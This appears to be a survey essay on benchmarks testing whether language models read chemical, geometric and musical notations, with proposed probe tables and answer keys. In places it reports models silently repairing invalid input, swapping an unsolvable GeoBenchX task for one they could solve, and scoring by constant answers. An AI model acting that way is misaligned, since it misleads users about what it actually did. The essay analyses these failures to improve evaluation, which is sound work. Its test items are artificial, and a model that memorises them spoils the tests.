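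Results from 2026 are mixed, partly because the benchmarks use different tasks. *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 4,484 examples, varying the wording of the questions and the notation of the molecules. GPT-5.6-Luna converted systematic names, which describe a molecule's structure in words, into the right SMILES string 15.8% of the time. It converted SMILES strings into a name for the right structure 9.0% of the time. ChemDFM-R, a chemistry-specialised model, scored 77.7% and 72.2% on the same two tasks.

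GPT-5.6-Luna's SMILES strings scored 0.885 out of 1 on a common measure of structural similarity, even though the model got the molecule wrong five times out of six. A string can score well by having roughly the right parts, and a misread string often has them.

ChemDIRT also shows how a model can score well without reading the molecule. In a test of whether drugs had failed clinical trials because of toxicity, four models scored exactly 90.5% under every wording of the question. DeepSeek-R1-Direct scored exactly 9.5%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the first four models always answered "not toxic" and DeepSeek-R1-Direct always answered "toxic".

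In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) try to separate skill with SMILES from other chemistry, using a diagnosis set of 50 single-step questions, 30 on writing down structures and 20 on properties. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answered each question eight times. Given a compound's common name, such as quinine, the models produced the systematic name 44.5 to 78.8% of the time and the SMILES string 29.4 to 56.6% of the time. The reasoning models answered about 90% of the property questions correctly. So the models could answer many questions about the compounds but often couldn't write their structures in SMILES.

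Hu and colleagues call the comprehension and generation of SMILES the primary bottleneck for language models in chemistry. The diagnosis set supports this only for generation. None of its SMILES questions gives the model a string to read, and a model can fail simply because it cannot recall quinine's structure. Hu and colleagues also report that differences in SMILES performance account for about 82% of the variance in scores on their main benchmark. But questions that involve generating a structure are worth 172 of its 262 points, so they would dominate the variance even if SMILES were only moderately difficult.

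A test of newer models gives much higher scores. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy*, gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview a structure and a change described in words, and asked for the SMILES string of the result. The models got between 86% and 100% right, depending on the model and the set of molecules. A model has to find the right place in the string, change it and keep the rest intact, but it can copy most of the string without tracing every ring. All four models scored 100% on reversing a molecule's handedness, but that may only require exchanging `@` and `@@`.

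The same study shows why reading should be tested separately. GPT-5.5 reconstructed 99.6% of the molecules in a dataset on activity against HIV. When given the SMILES strings of those molecules directly, it correctly predicted whether they were active 34.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The model could apparently handle the notation but failed at the chemistry, so a parser would not have helped much. Without the reconstruction test, someone might well have blamed the notation for the low score.

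### Finding faults in descriptions and in strings

*MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) asked models to find mistakes, whereas the experiments above all asked for an answer. Language models described 525 molecules, and chemists marked 1,193 errors in the descriptions, such as a wrong chemical group or number of atoms. The tested models received the SMILES string and the flawed description and had to name which of six types of error were present.

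Grok-3 did best, naming 76.8% of the error types that were present, and 58.7% of those it named were correct. GPT-4o was particularly bad at spotting wrong counts and wrong positions, the errors that depend most directly on reading the string. Its F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the same two percentages, was 12.7 for counts and 7.9 for positions, compared with 51.0 overall. The models were also much better at finding errors than at fixing them. With GPT-4o as the judge, no model corrected more than 12.5% of the faulty passages.

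In this benchmark, the SMILES strings are valid, but every description contains at least one error. A model has to read the string to notice the conflict, so the results are indirect evidence about whether it can read SMILES. They don't show whether a model would object to a broken string or how often it would criticise a correct description.

None of the chemistry benchmarks described here measures how often a model flags an invalid SMILES string when it hasn't been warned about it. In the closest experiment, Tao and colleagues told models that a string was invalid and asked for a corrected one. That tests repair, but users of a deployed model usually don't know that a string is invalid, so they can't warn the model.

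The missing test would be easy to build. Tao and colleagues sorted invalid strings into six types by the error message from RDKit. Five of them are easy to make from sound strings:

| Sound string | Broken version | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `CC(C)O` | `CC(C)O)` | The last parenthesis has no partner |
| `c1ccc2ccccc2c1` | `c1ccc2ccccc2c` | The digit 1 appears only once, so its ring never closes |
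| `C1CO1` | `CC1O1` | The ring digit joins two atoms that already share a bond |
| `CC(C)(C)C` | `CC(C)(C)(C)C` | The central carbon has five bonds |
| `c1ccccc1` | `c1cccc1` | Each carbon needs exactly one double bond, and five atoms can't pair up |

A model can catch the first two by counting symbols, but it has to follow the structure or know some chemistry to catch the other three. For each pair, the tester could ask how many carbons the molecule has. If users are likely to paste strings that another language model wrote, the test should include more items with mismatched parentheses than with any other error, because they made up about half of the invalid strings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Too many bonds on an atom was the second most common error, at about 22%.

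### Strings that are always valid

The SELFIES notation avoids invalid strings, but it is no easier to read. In SELFIES, isopropanol is `[C][C][Branch1][C][C][O]`. `[Branch1]` opens a branch, and the symbol after it gives the branch's length. Here that symbol is `[C]`, which means a branch of one symbol, so the string contains four `[C]`s although the molecule has only three carbons. If `[Branch1]` is removed, all four count as carbons and the string describes butanol, a different alcohol.

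GPT-4 was also slightly worse at reading SELFIES than at reading SMILES. When Tao and colleagues had it describe molecules in words, its descriptions overlapped less with the reference texts when the input was in SELFIES, with a BLEU score of 48.8 compared with 52.5 for SMILES. They suggest that the main reason is exposure, because SMILES dates from 1988 and SELFIES from 2020, so far more text contains SMILES. But they also cite earlier studies in which models trained on SELFIES did worse than models trained on SMILES, so exposure may not be the whole explanation.

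The repair tool SmiSelf lets the model write SMILES and uses SELFIES only to fix invalid output. One example is `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)`. SmiSelf first skips the extra parenthesis and builds a molecule in which one ring carbon has five bonds. It then converts the molecule to SELFIES and back. The SELFIES rules keep track of how many bonds each atom has left. This ring carbon has only one, so the double bond that follows the ring becomes a single bond, which gives aspirin.

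The rule has no information about what the writer meant, even when its repair looks excellent. It works from left to right, so the result can depend on which end the string starts from. For the impossible string `C#C=C`, it keeps the triple bond and reduces the double bond to a single one, which gives propyne. If the same structure is written from the other end, as `C=C#C`, the rule keeps the double bond and reduces the triple bond to a double one, which gives allene.

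Repairing an invalid string rarely produces the intended molecule. SmiSelf raised the share of valid strings from GPT-4 from 89.9% to 100%, but exact matches with the target rose only from 28.0% to 28.2%, so about one repaired string in fifty was right. Using GPT-3.5 to make the corrections raised validity to 98.1% and left exact matches at 28.0%. A parser would have rejected all of the invalid strings before the repair, but it accepts the repaired strings that encode the wrong molecule.

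The same problem affects a model that reads a string. If the model repairs an invalid string without saying so, or misreads a valid one as a different real molecule, every later validity check will pass. Validity checks are still useful in deployment, as a later section explains, but only a comparison with the original input can reveal that the model has changed the molecule.

### Expressed confidence and chemical validity

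If a model's wording were less confident when its chemistry was wrong, users would have some warning even without a parser. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025) looked for this connection in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*. They trained two Mistral models, Ministral-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small, on chemistry data. Training raised the share of Magistral Small's molecules that were chemically valid from 50.6% to 97.4%. Magistral Small writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Malikussaid and Nuha sorted that reasoning into high, moderate and low confidence by its wording.

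When Magistral Small made a syntax error or a basic chemical validity error, it expressed low confidence 78% of the time. For subtler problems, such as wrong handedness or an implausible reaction, it expressed appropriate uncertainty only 42% of the time. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on flawed descriptions, where it had the most trouble noticing errors that required careful tracking of the structure.

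The 78% is imprecise, though, because it is based on only about ten errors. After training, syntax errors occurred in 1.2% of the 500 test tasks and chemically impossible structures in 0.9%. If the actual count was 7 out of 9, for instance, the 95% interval would be 45% to 94%. Malikussaid and Nuha also don't report how often the model expressed low confidence about valid molecules. If it did so for most of them too, its low confidence would be of little use as a warning.

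The study also concerns molecules that the model wrote itself. A model may hesitate over a design it is unsure of and still be fully confident about a string it has misread. The hesitation was in the model's reasoning, so users would not see it in an application that shows only the final answer.

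## Testing vector geometries and drawings

Programs can mark answers about shapes as easily as answers about molecules, because free software such as GeoPandas computes areas, distances and overlaps. But interpreting a shape depends more on information outside the string. `CC(C)O` is isopropanol wherever it appears, whereas `POINT(2 48)` is in France if longitude comes first and off the coast of Somalia if latitude does. Misreading a coordinate usually produces another valid coordinate, so neither a parser nor the model detects an error.

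### One rectangle in three notations

This is the 4-by-3 rectangle from the first section in well-known text (WKT), in GeoJSON and in SVG:

`POLYGON((0 0, 4 0, 4 3, 0 3, 0 0))`

`{"type":"Polygon","coordinates":[[[0,0],[4,0],[4,3],[0,3],[0,0]]]}`

`<path d="M0 0 h4 v3 h-4 z"/>`

GeoJSON stores map data as labelled text and nested lists. Like WKT, it repeats the first corner to close a ring and treats any further ring as a hole. Its current standard specifies the reference system, which ties numbers to places on the Earth, and puts longitude first. Plain WKT specifies neither the reference system nor the coordinate order.

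SVG is a language for drawings on web pages. `M` moves the pen to a point, `h` and `v` draw horizontal and vertical lines, and `z` draws a line back to the start. The vertical axis points down, so the rectangle lies below its first corner. Lower-case commands measure from the current point and capitals use absolute coordinates, so `h4` draws a line 4 units to the right, while `H4` draws a horizontal line to x = 4.

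Drawings also nest. In this example, two groups surround a rectangle:

`<g transform="translate(10 0)"><g transform="scale(2)"><rect x="5" width="4" height="3"/></g></g>`

The innermost transform applies first, so the left edge is scaled from 5 to 10 and then shifted to 20. A reader who shifts first gets 30.

SVG and WKT also handle holes differently. Under SVG's default rule, an inner outline cuts a hole only if it runs in the opposite direction to the outer one. The path `M0 0 h9 v9 h-9 z M3 3 h3 v3 h-3 z` draws a solid square, although it looks like a square with a hole, because both outlines run clockwise. The equivalent rings in WKT would make a hole whichever way they ran.

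Each of these conventions makes a good reading probe, because using the wrong one gives a predictable wrong answer:

| Input | Reading probe | Answer | Answer under the wrong convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| `M2 0 h4` | Where does the line end horizontally? | 6 | 4 |
| The nested rectangle | Where is its left edge? | 20 | 30 |
| The two-outline path | How much area does it fill? | 81 | 72 |
| `POINT(2 48)`, longitude first | What is the latitude? | 48 | 2 |

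The tester should first strip out labels such as `id="sofa"`, which give away what a drawing shows.

### A valid shape in the wrong place

Ji, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning*, tested models on map data for Madison, Wisconsin, written in WKT with longitude first. A plot of land there could look like this:

`POLYGON((-89.36 43.12, -89.35 43.12, -89.35 43.13, -89.36 43.13, -89.36 43.12))`

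Suppose someone exports the same plot with latitude first:

`POLYGON((43.12 -89.36, 43.12 -89.35, 43.13 -89.35, 43.13 -89.36, 43.12 -89.36))`

A program that expects longitude first now puts the plot about 72 km from the South Pole, and the usual checks all pass:

1. The ring still closes, so the parser accepts it.
2. The outline doesn't cross itself, so the shape is valid.
3. Latitudes run from −90 to 90, so −89.36 is in range. A plot in Denver, at 105 degrees west, would have failed here.
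4. The area in square degrees is unchanged. On the ground, though, the plot's east–west width shrinks from about 810 metres to 13, because lines of longitude converge towards the pole.

Checking that the coordinates fall in the expected region would catch the error, as would asking the user which order the coordinates are in. Unlike a parser, a language model can also compare the coordinates with the surrounding text. If the prompt places the plot in Wisconsin and the coordinates put it somewhere else, the model should flag the contradiction.

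Users will paste coordinates both latitude first and longitude first. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) puts latitude first, the reverse of Ji and colleagues. One of its examples converts latitude 19.37, longitude 95.22 to UTM, a system that divides the world into 60 numbered zones and measures in metres within each. The result is zone 46N, 732668 east, 2143080 north. If the zone number is lost, the other two numbers match a place in each of the 60 northern zones.

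### How two shapes relate

Ji and colleagues gave models two shapes in WKT and asked which of seven relations held between them: equals, disjoint, touches, crosses, overlaps, within or contains. The shapes were real roads, land parcels, census areas and points of interest. Each possible combination of relation and shape types had 40 test pairs, and the disjoint pairs lay close together so that the answer wasn't obvious.

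GPT-4 was right 63% of the time without worked examples and 67% with them. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 42% and 48%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small reasoning model, reached 56% at best. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step lowered its score to 61%. When the prompt laid out the official decision procedure, an early mistake, such as misjudging whether the two interiors meet, often led to errors in later steps.

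These scores are an early baseline, and they depend on knowing the formal definitions of the seven relations, which differ from everyday usage, as well as on reading the input. A line's boundary is its two ends. The point `POINT(-89.355 43.124)` is one end of `LINESTRING(-89.3552 43.124, -89.355 43.124)`, so it touches the line, while a point halfway along would be within it. GPT-4 often answered "within" where the right answer was "touches", a mistake it could make even after reading every number correctly. Asking "is the point one of the line's ends?" would distinguish misreading the coordinates from misapplying the definition.

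A second experiment gives better evidence of misreading. Ji and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a shape that had a given relation to another. Its output was valid WKT 99.9% of the time but had the right relation only 76% of the time. Some errors involved lines that end where they begin. In WKT, a closed `LINESTRING` is only an outline, but GPT-4 sometimes treated it as a filled polygon. When the researchers relabelled such lines as polygons, 223 of 391 queries had the requested relation. The model seems to have judged the shape by its coordinates and ignored the keyword in front of them.

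Polygons with holes led to errors even when GPT-4 was given no coordinates. The City of Shullsburg, Wisconsin, sits in a hole in the Town of Shullsburg, so formally the two only touch. GPT-4 consistently turned descriptions such as "is within" into the formal relation "within". Most people would understand the words that way, but a map database would return "touches". A test for WKT should therefore include a few polygons with holes and ask whether a point in the hole belongs to the shape.

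### Reading coordinates and computing with them

GPSBench is much larger and tests newer models. It has 57,800 items in 17 tasks. Nine tasks need only calculation, such as finding the distance between two points, and eight also need knowledge of the world, such as naming the city at a location. Truong and colleagues tested 14 models without tools or worked examples. The models averaged 57.8% on calculation and 67.7% on applied geography, but GPT-5.1 did better on calculation (84.4%) than on geography (72.0%).

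For numerical tasks, the score is 100% minus the average percentage error, not the share of correct answers. GPT-5.1's 99.9% on distances means its answers were off by 0.1% on average, which is excellent. But a model that was always off by 10% would score 90% without getting a single answer right.

Format conversion, where a model turns 32°3′9.0″S into −32.0525, is the closest task to a test of reading. The average score on it was at least 97% in every region of the world, but the average was under 25% for calculating the area of a polygon on a sphere and for finding a point part of the way along a route. So the models could mostly read coordinates, and the failures were in the calculation. A deployer with these results should give the model a geometry library and not worry much about the notation.

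The polygon score may be unreliable. A sample item in the paper has corners in East Africa, India and China and a stated area of 30,829 km², but a triangle with those corners covers roughly 850,000 km². The paper shortened its samples for print, so the real items may be correct. Nearly all the models fail this task, so it's worth recomputing a few of the stated areas before concluding that the models can't do it.

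Applied geography questions mostly test memory. Models given a location named the right country 59% to 97% of the time and the right city 1% to 23%. Supplying coordinates can correct false assumptions. Models tended to say that Toronto is north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States, but they answered correctly when the prompt included the latitudes (43.7 for Toronto, 45.5 for Portland). Accuracy on questions of this type rose from 70% to 100%, although the whole set had only 22 questions.

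### Floor plans as text

*FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models 2,000 room layouts as structured text, without images or tools, and asked eight questions about each layout. Of the layouts, 1,800 were synthetic and 200 came from realistic, more irregular floor plans.

One sample room has the outline `[[0,0],[4,0],[4,6],[0,6]]`. It doesn't repeat the first corner, which is valid in this format but not in GeoJSON. The room contains a table with the box `[1.2,2.0,2.8,3.2]`. These are two opposite corners, so the table is 1.6 metres by 1.2. Other software writes a corner followed by a width and height, which would make the table 2.8 by 3.2, and it would still fit in the room. The sample question asks whether a chest of 2.5 by 1 metres fits without overlapping anything. The answer is yes under both readings, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model understood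 the box. The table's width is a better question because it differs between the two readings.

Average accuracy varied greatly with the type of question and the type of layout:

| Questions | Synthetic layouts | Realistic layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and angles | 89% | 46% |
| Whether things fit, block a view or can slide | 72% | 46% |
| Free floor space, largest empty box, shortest path | 35% | 12% |

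On the realistic layouts, GPT-4.1 was right about distances between objects 56% of the time without a Python interpreter and 99% of the time with one. Even with the interpreter, it had to read the layout to get the right numbers into its code. The main obstacle must therefore have been arithmetic, especially finding the centre of an outline with many corners, rather than reading.

The interpreter also raised accuracy on visibility questions from 47% to 87%. But accuracy fell from 25% to 13% on shortest-path questions, and from 7.5% to 3% on finding the largest empty box. Those tasks need a suitable algorithm, and the model didn't write one. Rodionov and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is reasoning about spatial constraints. That is convincing for the path and box questions, but their own result on distances points to arithmetic.

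### Declining a task that can't be done

The tasks described so far all had a right answer. *GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) mixes solvable map tasks with deliberately unsolvable ones. The model being tested could call 23 functions to load data, combine tables, draw maps and so on. One of them, `reject_task`, reports that the task is impossible with the available data or tools. Another language model then compared the sequence of calls with a reference solution, which for an unsolvable task is to reject it.

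Of the eight models in the later round of tests, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best overall. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did nearly as well, and the last two were better at identifying unsolvable tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate because it tended to give a solution instead of rejecting the task.

That preference can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are unsolvable. A model that solves 60% of the solvable tasks and never rejects a task would score 42. A model that solves only 50% of the solvable tasks but rejects 80% of the unsolvable ones would score 59.

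The first round of tests, with a partly different set of models, had the same pattern. It included 202 tasks in four groups of increasing difficulty. These are the percentages of solutions that matched the reference in the three harder groups:

| Model | Combining and mapping data | Spatial operations | Heatmaps and contour lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 36 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 | 40 | 13 |
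| GPT-4o | 65 | 42 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39 | 26 | 53 |
| o3-mini | 46 | 39 | 61 |

The two small models more likely did best on the hardest tasks by rejecting more of them than by solving more of them, since Krechetova and Kochedykov report that both excelled at spotting unsolvable tasks. On heatmaps and contour lines, Claude Sonnet 3.7's solutions averaged about six steps longer than the reference, compared with 0.2 for o3-mini, as one would expect if Claude kept working where a single call to `reject_task` was correct. The small models did worse on easy tasks, perhaps in part because they rejected some they could have solved. These explanations are hard to confirm without separate counts of misses and false alarms.

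Two of the recurring errors resemble silent repair. Some models used whatever regions the data covered, although the prompt told them to treat partial coverage as missing data. Others changed the task into one they could solve.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It told models to reject tasks that the data or tools couldn't support, but also not to ask the user questions, to keep going until they had a result, and to infer reasonable values for missing information. A model that filled a gap followed the last instruction but broke the first. Claude Sonnet 4's low score therefore partly reflects how it resolved that conflict, and the models might rank differently if the prompt didn't tell them to infer missing values.

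The tasks were unsolvable because data or tools were missing, and the models worked with named datasets instead of reading raw coordinates. The results are good evidence of how willing models are to decline, but only indirect evidence of how they handle malformed shapes. They don't test whether a model notices that it has misread a valid shape.

### Near-perfect scores on a newer test

Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* reports much better results on an 80-question test of reasoning about 3D scenes. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 93.8%. Nine of the 16 models answered every question about relations and topology correctly, and another four answered nearly all of them correctly.

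Newer models surely account for part of the difference between Snap's results and those of the WKT study, but the tests differ too, so the problems in the WKT study may remain. Ji and colleagues asked models to choose one of seven formal relations for pairs of real map shapes, including awkward cases such as a point on the end of a line. Snap's questions involve objects in a scene and call for answers such as true or false, a number or a position. Snap's scoring, unlike GeoBenchX's, gives no credit for rejecting an impossible task, so a model isn't penalized for always producing an answer.

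The test is also small. Its seven categories average about 11 questions each, and a perfect score on 11 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of 76%.

Models had more trouble with conventions. The best models answered 7 of 12 questions on vector methods correctly, and all 16 models failed to compute the direction for a step to the left. The usual method is to take the cross product of "up" and "forward", which gives a third direction at right angles to both. If forward is (0, 0, −1) and up is (0, 1, 0), then up × forward is (−1, 0, 0), which points left in a system where x increases to the right. Reversing the order gives (1, 0, 0), which points right. Most models used the wrong order or returned the direction to the right, and, as with swapped coordinates, the result was still a valid direction.

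Snap also marked answers in this category wrong if they left out a required step, such as scaling a direction to length 1, or lacked the final answer block, so not every failure was a misread convention. When all 16 models fail a question, someone should read the replies to find out which of these happened.

Extra reasoning didn't help on Snap's test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed at 90.0% with it, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each dropped by 2 points. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026) found that reasoning did help small Qwen3 models on geographic tasks, closing the gap to much larger models. Extra reasoning can fix a calculation, but it helps little if the model starts from the wrong convention.

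Models found editing harder than answering questions. In one task, they received a screen layout and had to make every movable element visible, without overlaps or unnecessary changes. Five of six models failed, typically by choosing the wrong depth or moving an extra object. Snap also found that models became less reliable as the scene description got longer.

The same kind of test works for SVG. The tester asks for one precise change, such as moving a particular rectangle 5 units to the right, and a program compares the edited file with the original element by element. If a long drawing exceeds the model's output limit, the reply stops before the closing `</svg>` tag. A parser will reject that reply, even though the model may have read the drawing correctly. The tester needs to count such replies separately, and can avoid most of them by asking for only the changed element.

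## Testing musical scores

Musical notes, like map data, must be interpreted using conventions that the notes themselves don't contain, such as the key and the meter. Famous pieces cause a further problem because a model may recognise a Bach fugue, for example, and answer questions from memory without reading the notes.

### One bar in four forms

Take a bar of four quarter notes in D major: D, F sharp, A and the D above. In ABC, after the header lines `M:4/4`, `L:1/4` and `K:D`, it is:

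`DFAd|`

LilyPond, a typesetting language that looks more like program code, has:

`\time 4/4 \key d \major d'4 fis' a' d''`

MusicXML, a common format for moving scores between notation programs, gives each note its own block. This is the F sharp:

`<note><pitch><step>F</step><alter>1</alter><octave>4</octave></pitch><duration>1</duration></note>`

The fourth form is the printed page.

As in the earlier ABC example, the key determines the sharp and the `L:` line sets the note lengths. Without that line, these letters would be eighth notes and would fill only half the bar.

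LilyPond writes the sharp out as `fis`. A plain `f'` would be F natural, even in D major. The `4` for a quarter note applies to the following notes until another number replaces it. Bar lines are optional because the program works out their positions from the meter.

MusicXML gives each note's pitch in full and puts each bar in a numbered element, but a duration such as `1` is in units that the file defines elsewhere. In printed notation, a note's pitch depends on its height on the staff, the clef and the key signature, and bar numbers usually appear only at the start of each line of music.

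### Small models that beat GPT-5 at naming composers

*Can LLMs understand LilyPond?* (Spanio, Torabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LilyBench, which tests reading and writing in LilyPond, and reports results for four open-weight models with 14 to 22 billion parameters. The reading tasks are adapted from *ABC-Eval* (2025), which tested seven larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,086 questions about ABC scores. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the last row, which shows F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Guessing gives 25% in the first three rows.

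| Task | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Codestral-22B | Range in ABC-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the title | 90 | 94 | 68 | 84 | 23–40 |
| Pick the composer | 88 | 89 | 76 | 50 | 21–36 |
| Pick the genre | 94 | 96 | 92 | 79 | 23–35 |
| Count the bars exactly | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 30–99 |
| Find the bars with errors (F1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 6–27 |

The small models did far better than the large ones at recognising pieces and far worse at counting bars. Phi-4 is unlikely to know composers better than GPT-5 does, so the difference probably comes from the files. ABC-Eval's composer and genre questions use scores that software transcribed from MIDI, a format that records which notes sound and when. LilyBench uses scores from Mutopia, a library whose LilyPond files normally open with a header giving the title, composer and style. Spanio and colleagues took the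 correct titles from that header and gave the models raw LilyPond text. They don't say whether they removed the header first. If they left it in, the models could have copied the answers.

The results on the emotion questions fit this explanation. Both benchmarks took these questions from the same collection of piano pieces, where no such header gives the answer, and the small models scored between 0% and 42%. But removing the header wouldn't be enough to test whether a model can read the score, since it could also identify a piece from lyrics, a list of instruments or a famous opening.

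A model can count bars in ABC by counting the bar lines, but in LilyPond it may have to add up the note lengths. LilyBench's scores had up to 1,508 bars, and the models' answers were typically off by 37 to 56. They tended to answer 16, 24, 32 or 40, which are common lengths for a musical section, whatever the score contained. LilyBench also limited answers to 20 tokens and allowed no reasoning steps, and few musicians could count several hundred bars at a glance either.

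ABC-Eval suggests that working through the score helps a lot. DeepSeek-chat, which answers directly, counted the bars correctly 30% of the time, while DeepSeek-reasoner, which reasons before answering, was correct 91% of the time.

### Finding errors in a score

In the error-detection task, each score contained several inserted errors, and the model had to list the bars containing them. This task is more relevant to broken input than most of the evidence so far. The best model in *ABC-Eval*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 of 27. In LilyBench, even the meaningless key signature `\key xx \nonsense` went undetected.

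Spanio and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the task's format. The models had to identify and locate the errors in one step, then reply with bar numbers separated by spaces, a format none of them naturally used. Codestral had a similar problem with the emotion questions, scoring 0% because it never gave a valid option number. The F1 scores therefore don't separate overlooked errors from unusable replies.

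Reasoning helped here too, but it's unclear how much. DeepSeek-chat scored 6.3 and DeepSeek-reasoner scored 25.3. Spanio and colleagues cite ABC-Eval for a gain of about 40% from reasoning, but the 2025 version of ABC-Eval didn't use prompts that asked for reasoning steps. Its closest comparison of results with and without reasoning is between the two DeepSeek models.

Some of the inserted "errors" are also legal notation. ABC-Eval inserts five types: invalid headers such as `K:Rmin`, invalid notes, bars of the wrong length, sudden large leaps, and sharps or flats outside the key. Real music contains plenty of large leaps and notes outside the key. The paper's example of an invalid note value, `Z8`, is the standard ABC way to write eight bars of rest. A model that read the score perfectly could reasonably leave these alone and lose points for it.

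The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all 220 items come from 22 original scores. As in the chemistry test with flawed descriptions, every item contained errors, so the task doesn't measure how often a model raises false alarms or flags problems without being asked.

### Writing a file that compiles

Codestral was the best of the four models at writing LilyPond without examples. The LilyPond program could compile 79% of its files, compared with 71% of Phi-4's. But Codestral had the lowest average on the reading tasks, 47% against Phi-4's 65%, partly because it gave invalid option numbers.

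The share of files that compile is also easy to raise. With three simple handwritten examples in the prompt, all four models reached at least 97%, but their music became less similar to real Baroque scores on one of the study's two measures. Examples taken from real scores made the music more similar on that measure but cut the share that compiled to between 20% and 45%.

*Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (Kader, Sazzad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models wrote songs in two Bengali styles. The ABC notation was reasonably well formed, but even the strongest model was faithful to the requested style only 40% of the time. As with molecules, valid output is poor evidence that a model understands what it is writing.

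### Losing the place on the page

*Musical Score Understanding Benchmark* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MSU-Bench, a set of 1,800 open-ended questions about 150 complete scores. The questions cover four levels: opening information such as key and tempo, notes and markings in particular bars, harmony, and form. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy from ABC text, at 49.4%, but only 23.4% from page images. The highest accuracy from images was Claude Opus 4's 24.2%.

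Many of the questions require musical analysis, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score of 49% doesn't mean that it misread half the notes. The second level is closer to a reading test, and the model scored 56% on it when given ABC notation. Carone, Roman and Ripollés (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *LLMs can read music, but struggle to hear it*, using narrower tasks such as identifying a chord's type from MIDI data.

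Dai and colleagues see bar localisation, finding the bar that a question refers to, as a basic problem with page images. A model that looks at the wrong bar can describe it accurately and still give a wrong answer, and it may also get any later question that depends on the bar number wrong. In one example, Claude Opus 4 said that the theme of a Bach fugue enters in bar 2. It enters in bar 1, but the model had invented a full bar of rest at the start. In ABC, by contrast, bar lines are characters in the text, and the paper's sample labels each bar with its number.

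Difficulty finding the right bar can't explain the whole gap, though. The first-level questions cover only the opening of the piece, so the model doesn't have to find a numbered bar. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 22% on them from images, compared with 65% from ABC.

*Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. The researchers used a program to generate multiple-choice questions and answers from a score, then asked the same questions about its ABC text, its page image and a recording. On a set of choral pieces, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 75% of the time from ABC, 35% from images and 31% from audio, compared with 20% for guessing. The questions are about things like the fourth soprano note, so they don't depend on bar numbers either. But the researchers joined multi-page scores into single images, which probably made some of the scores impractical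 to read.

One of the failures reported for MSU-Bench is arguably good behaviour. Asked whether bar 54 of the same fugue has a perfect cadence (a standard closing pair of chords), Claude Opus 4 replied that it couldn't make out the notes clearly enough to tell. The prompt had told models to answer "Unknown" when they weren't certain. The benchmark counts the reply as a failure because the correct answer was "No", but a user would want this kind of warning from a model that can't read an intact score.

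Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Can LLMs "Reason" in Music?* that some older models scored as low as 10% on questions with four options because most of their replies asked for more information. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that guesses badly from one that declines to guess.

### Late-2026 models find the bar and misread the note

Dai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScore-Bench*, tested twelve newer models on 3,000 questions about page images. These are the scores of the four strongest overall, from 0 to 100:

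| Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read visible facts such as title and meter | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Mark where each bar is on the page | 98 | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| Give a note's written and sounding pitch | 82 | 76 | 56 | 55 |
| Work out which notes sound, joining tied ones | 77 | 66 | 46 | 32 |

These models almost always find the right bar, and their remaining errors are in reading the notes. In one question, the prompt gave the bar's position and asked for the highest note on the upper staff and its sounding pitch, two semitones lower. Claude Opus 5.5 answered F5 instead of B5, then lowered F5 by two semitones. The format and arithmetic were correct, so neither would have alerted a user to the error.

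The source of the image also matters. GPT-6 Astra answered every pitch question correctly on pages rendered by notation software, but only 57% on scanned prints. The two sets contain different music, so poor scans may not be the only cause of the gap.

Models still have difficulty with long scores. When they had to transcribe several pages into MusicXML, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error score of 40 and GPT-6 Astra had 51, where 0 is perfect and 100 is the worst. Much of Claude's lead came from producing fewer invalid files, 17 out of 125 compared with Astra's 38. On the 80 scores where both produced valid files, the two were about equal, at 33 and 35.

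These results all concern standard Western notation. Li, Xue and colleagues report in *BoYaEval* that models strong on general tasks struggle with images of ancient Chinese scores, which use different symbols for pitch and playing technique.

### Questions that memory cannot answer

In a score, the clues to leave out of a reading probe are titles, composers' names, lyrics and comments. These probes catch shortcuts specific to music, including a remembered tune:

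| Input | Reading probe | Answer | Answer from a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, `K:C`: `EEFA` | What is the fourth note? | A | G, from memory, because Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" begins E E F G |
| ABC, `K:D`: `DFAd` | Is the second note sharp? | Yes | No, because it has no sharp sign |
| LilyPond: `\key d \major d'4 f' a' d''` | Is the second note sharp? | No | Yes, from applying ABC's rule |
| LilyPond: `\time 4/4 d'4 fis' a' d'' d'1` | How many bars? | 2 | 1, because there is no bar line |
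| ABC: `"CM7" E F G A` | How many notes? | 4 | 5, from counting the C in the chord label |

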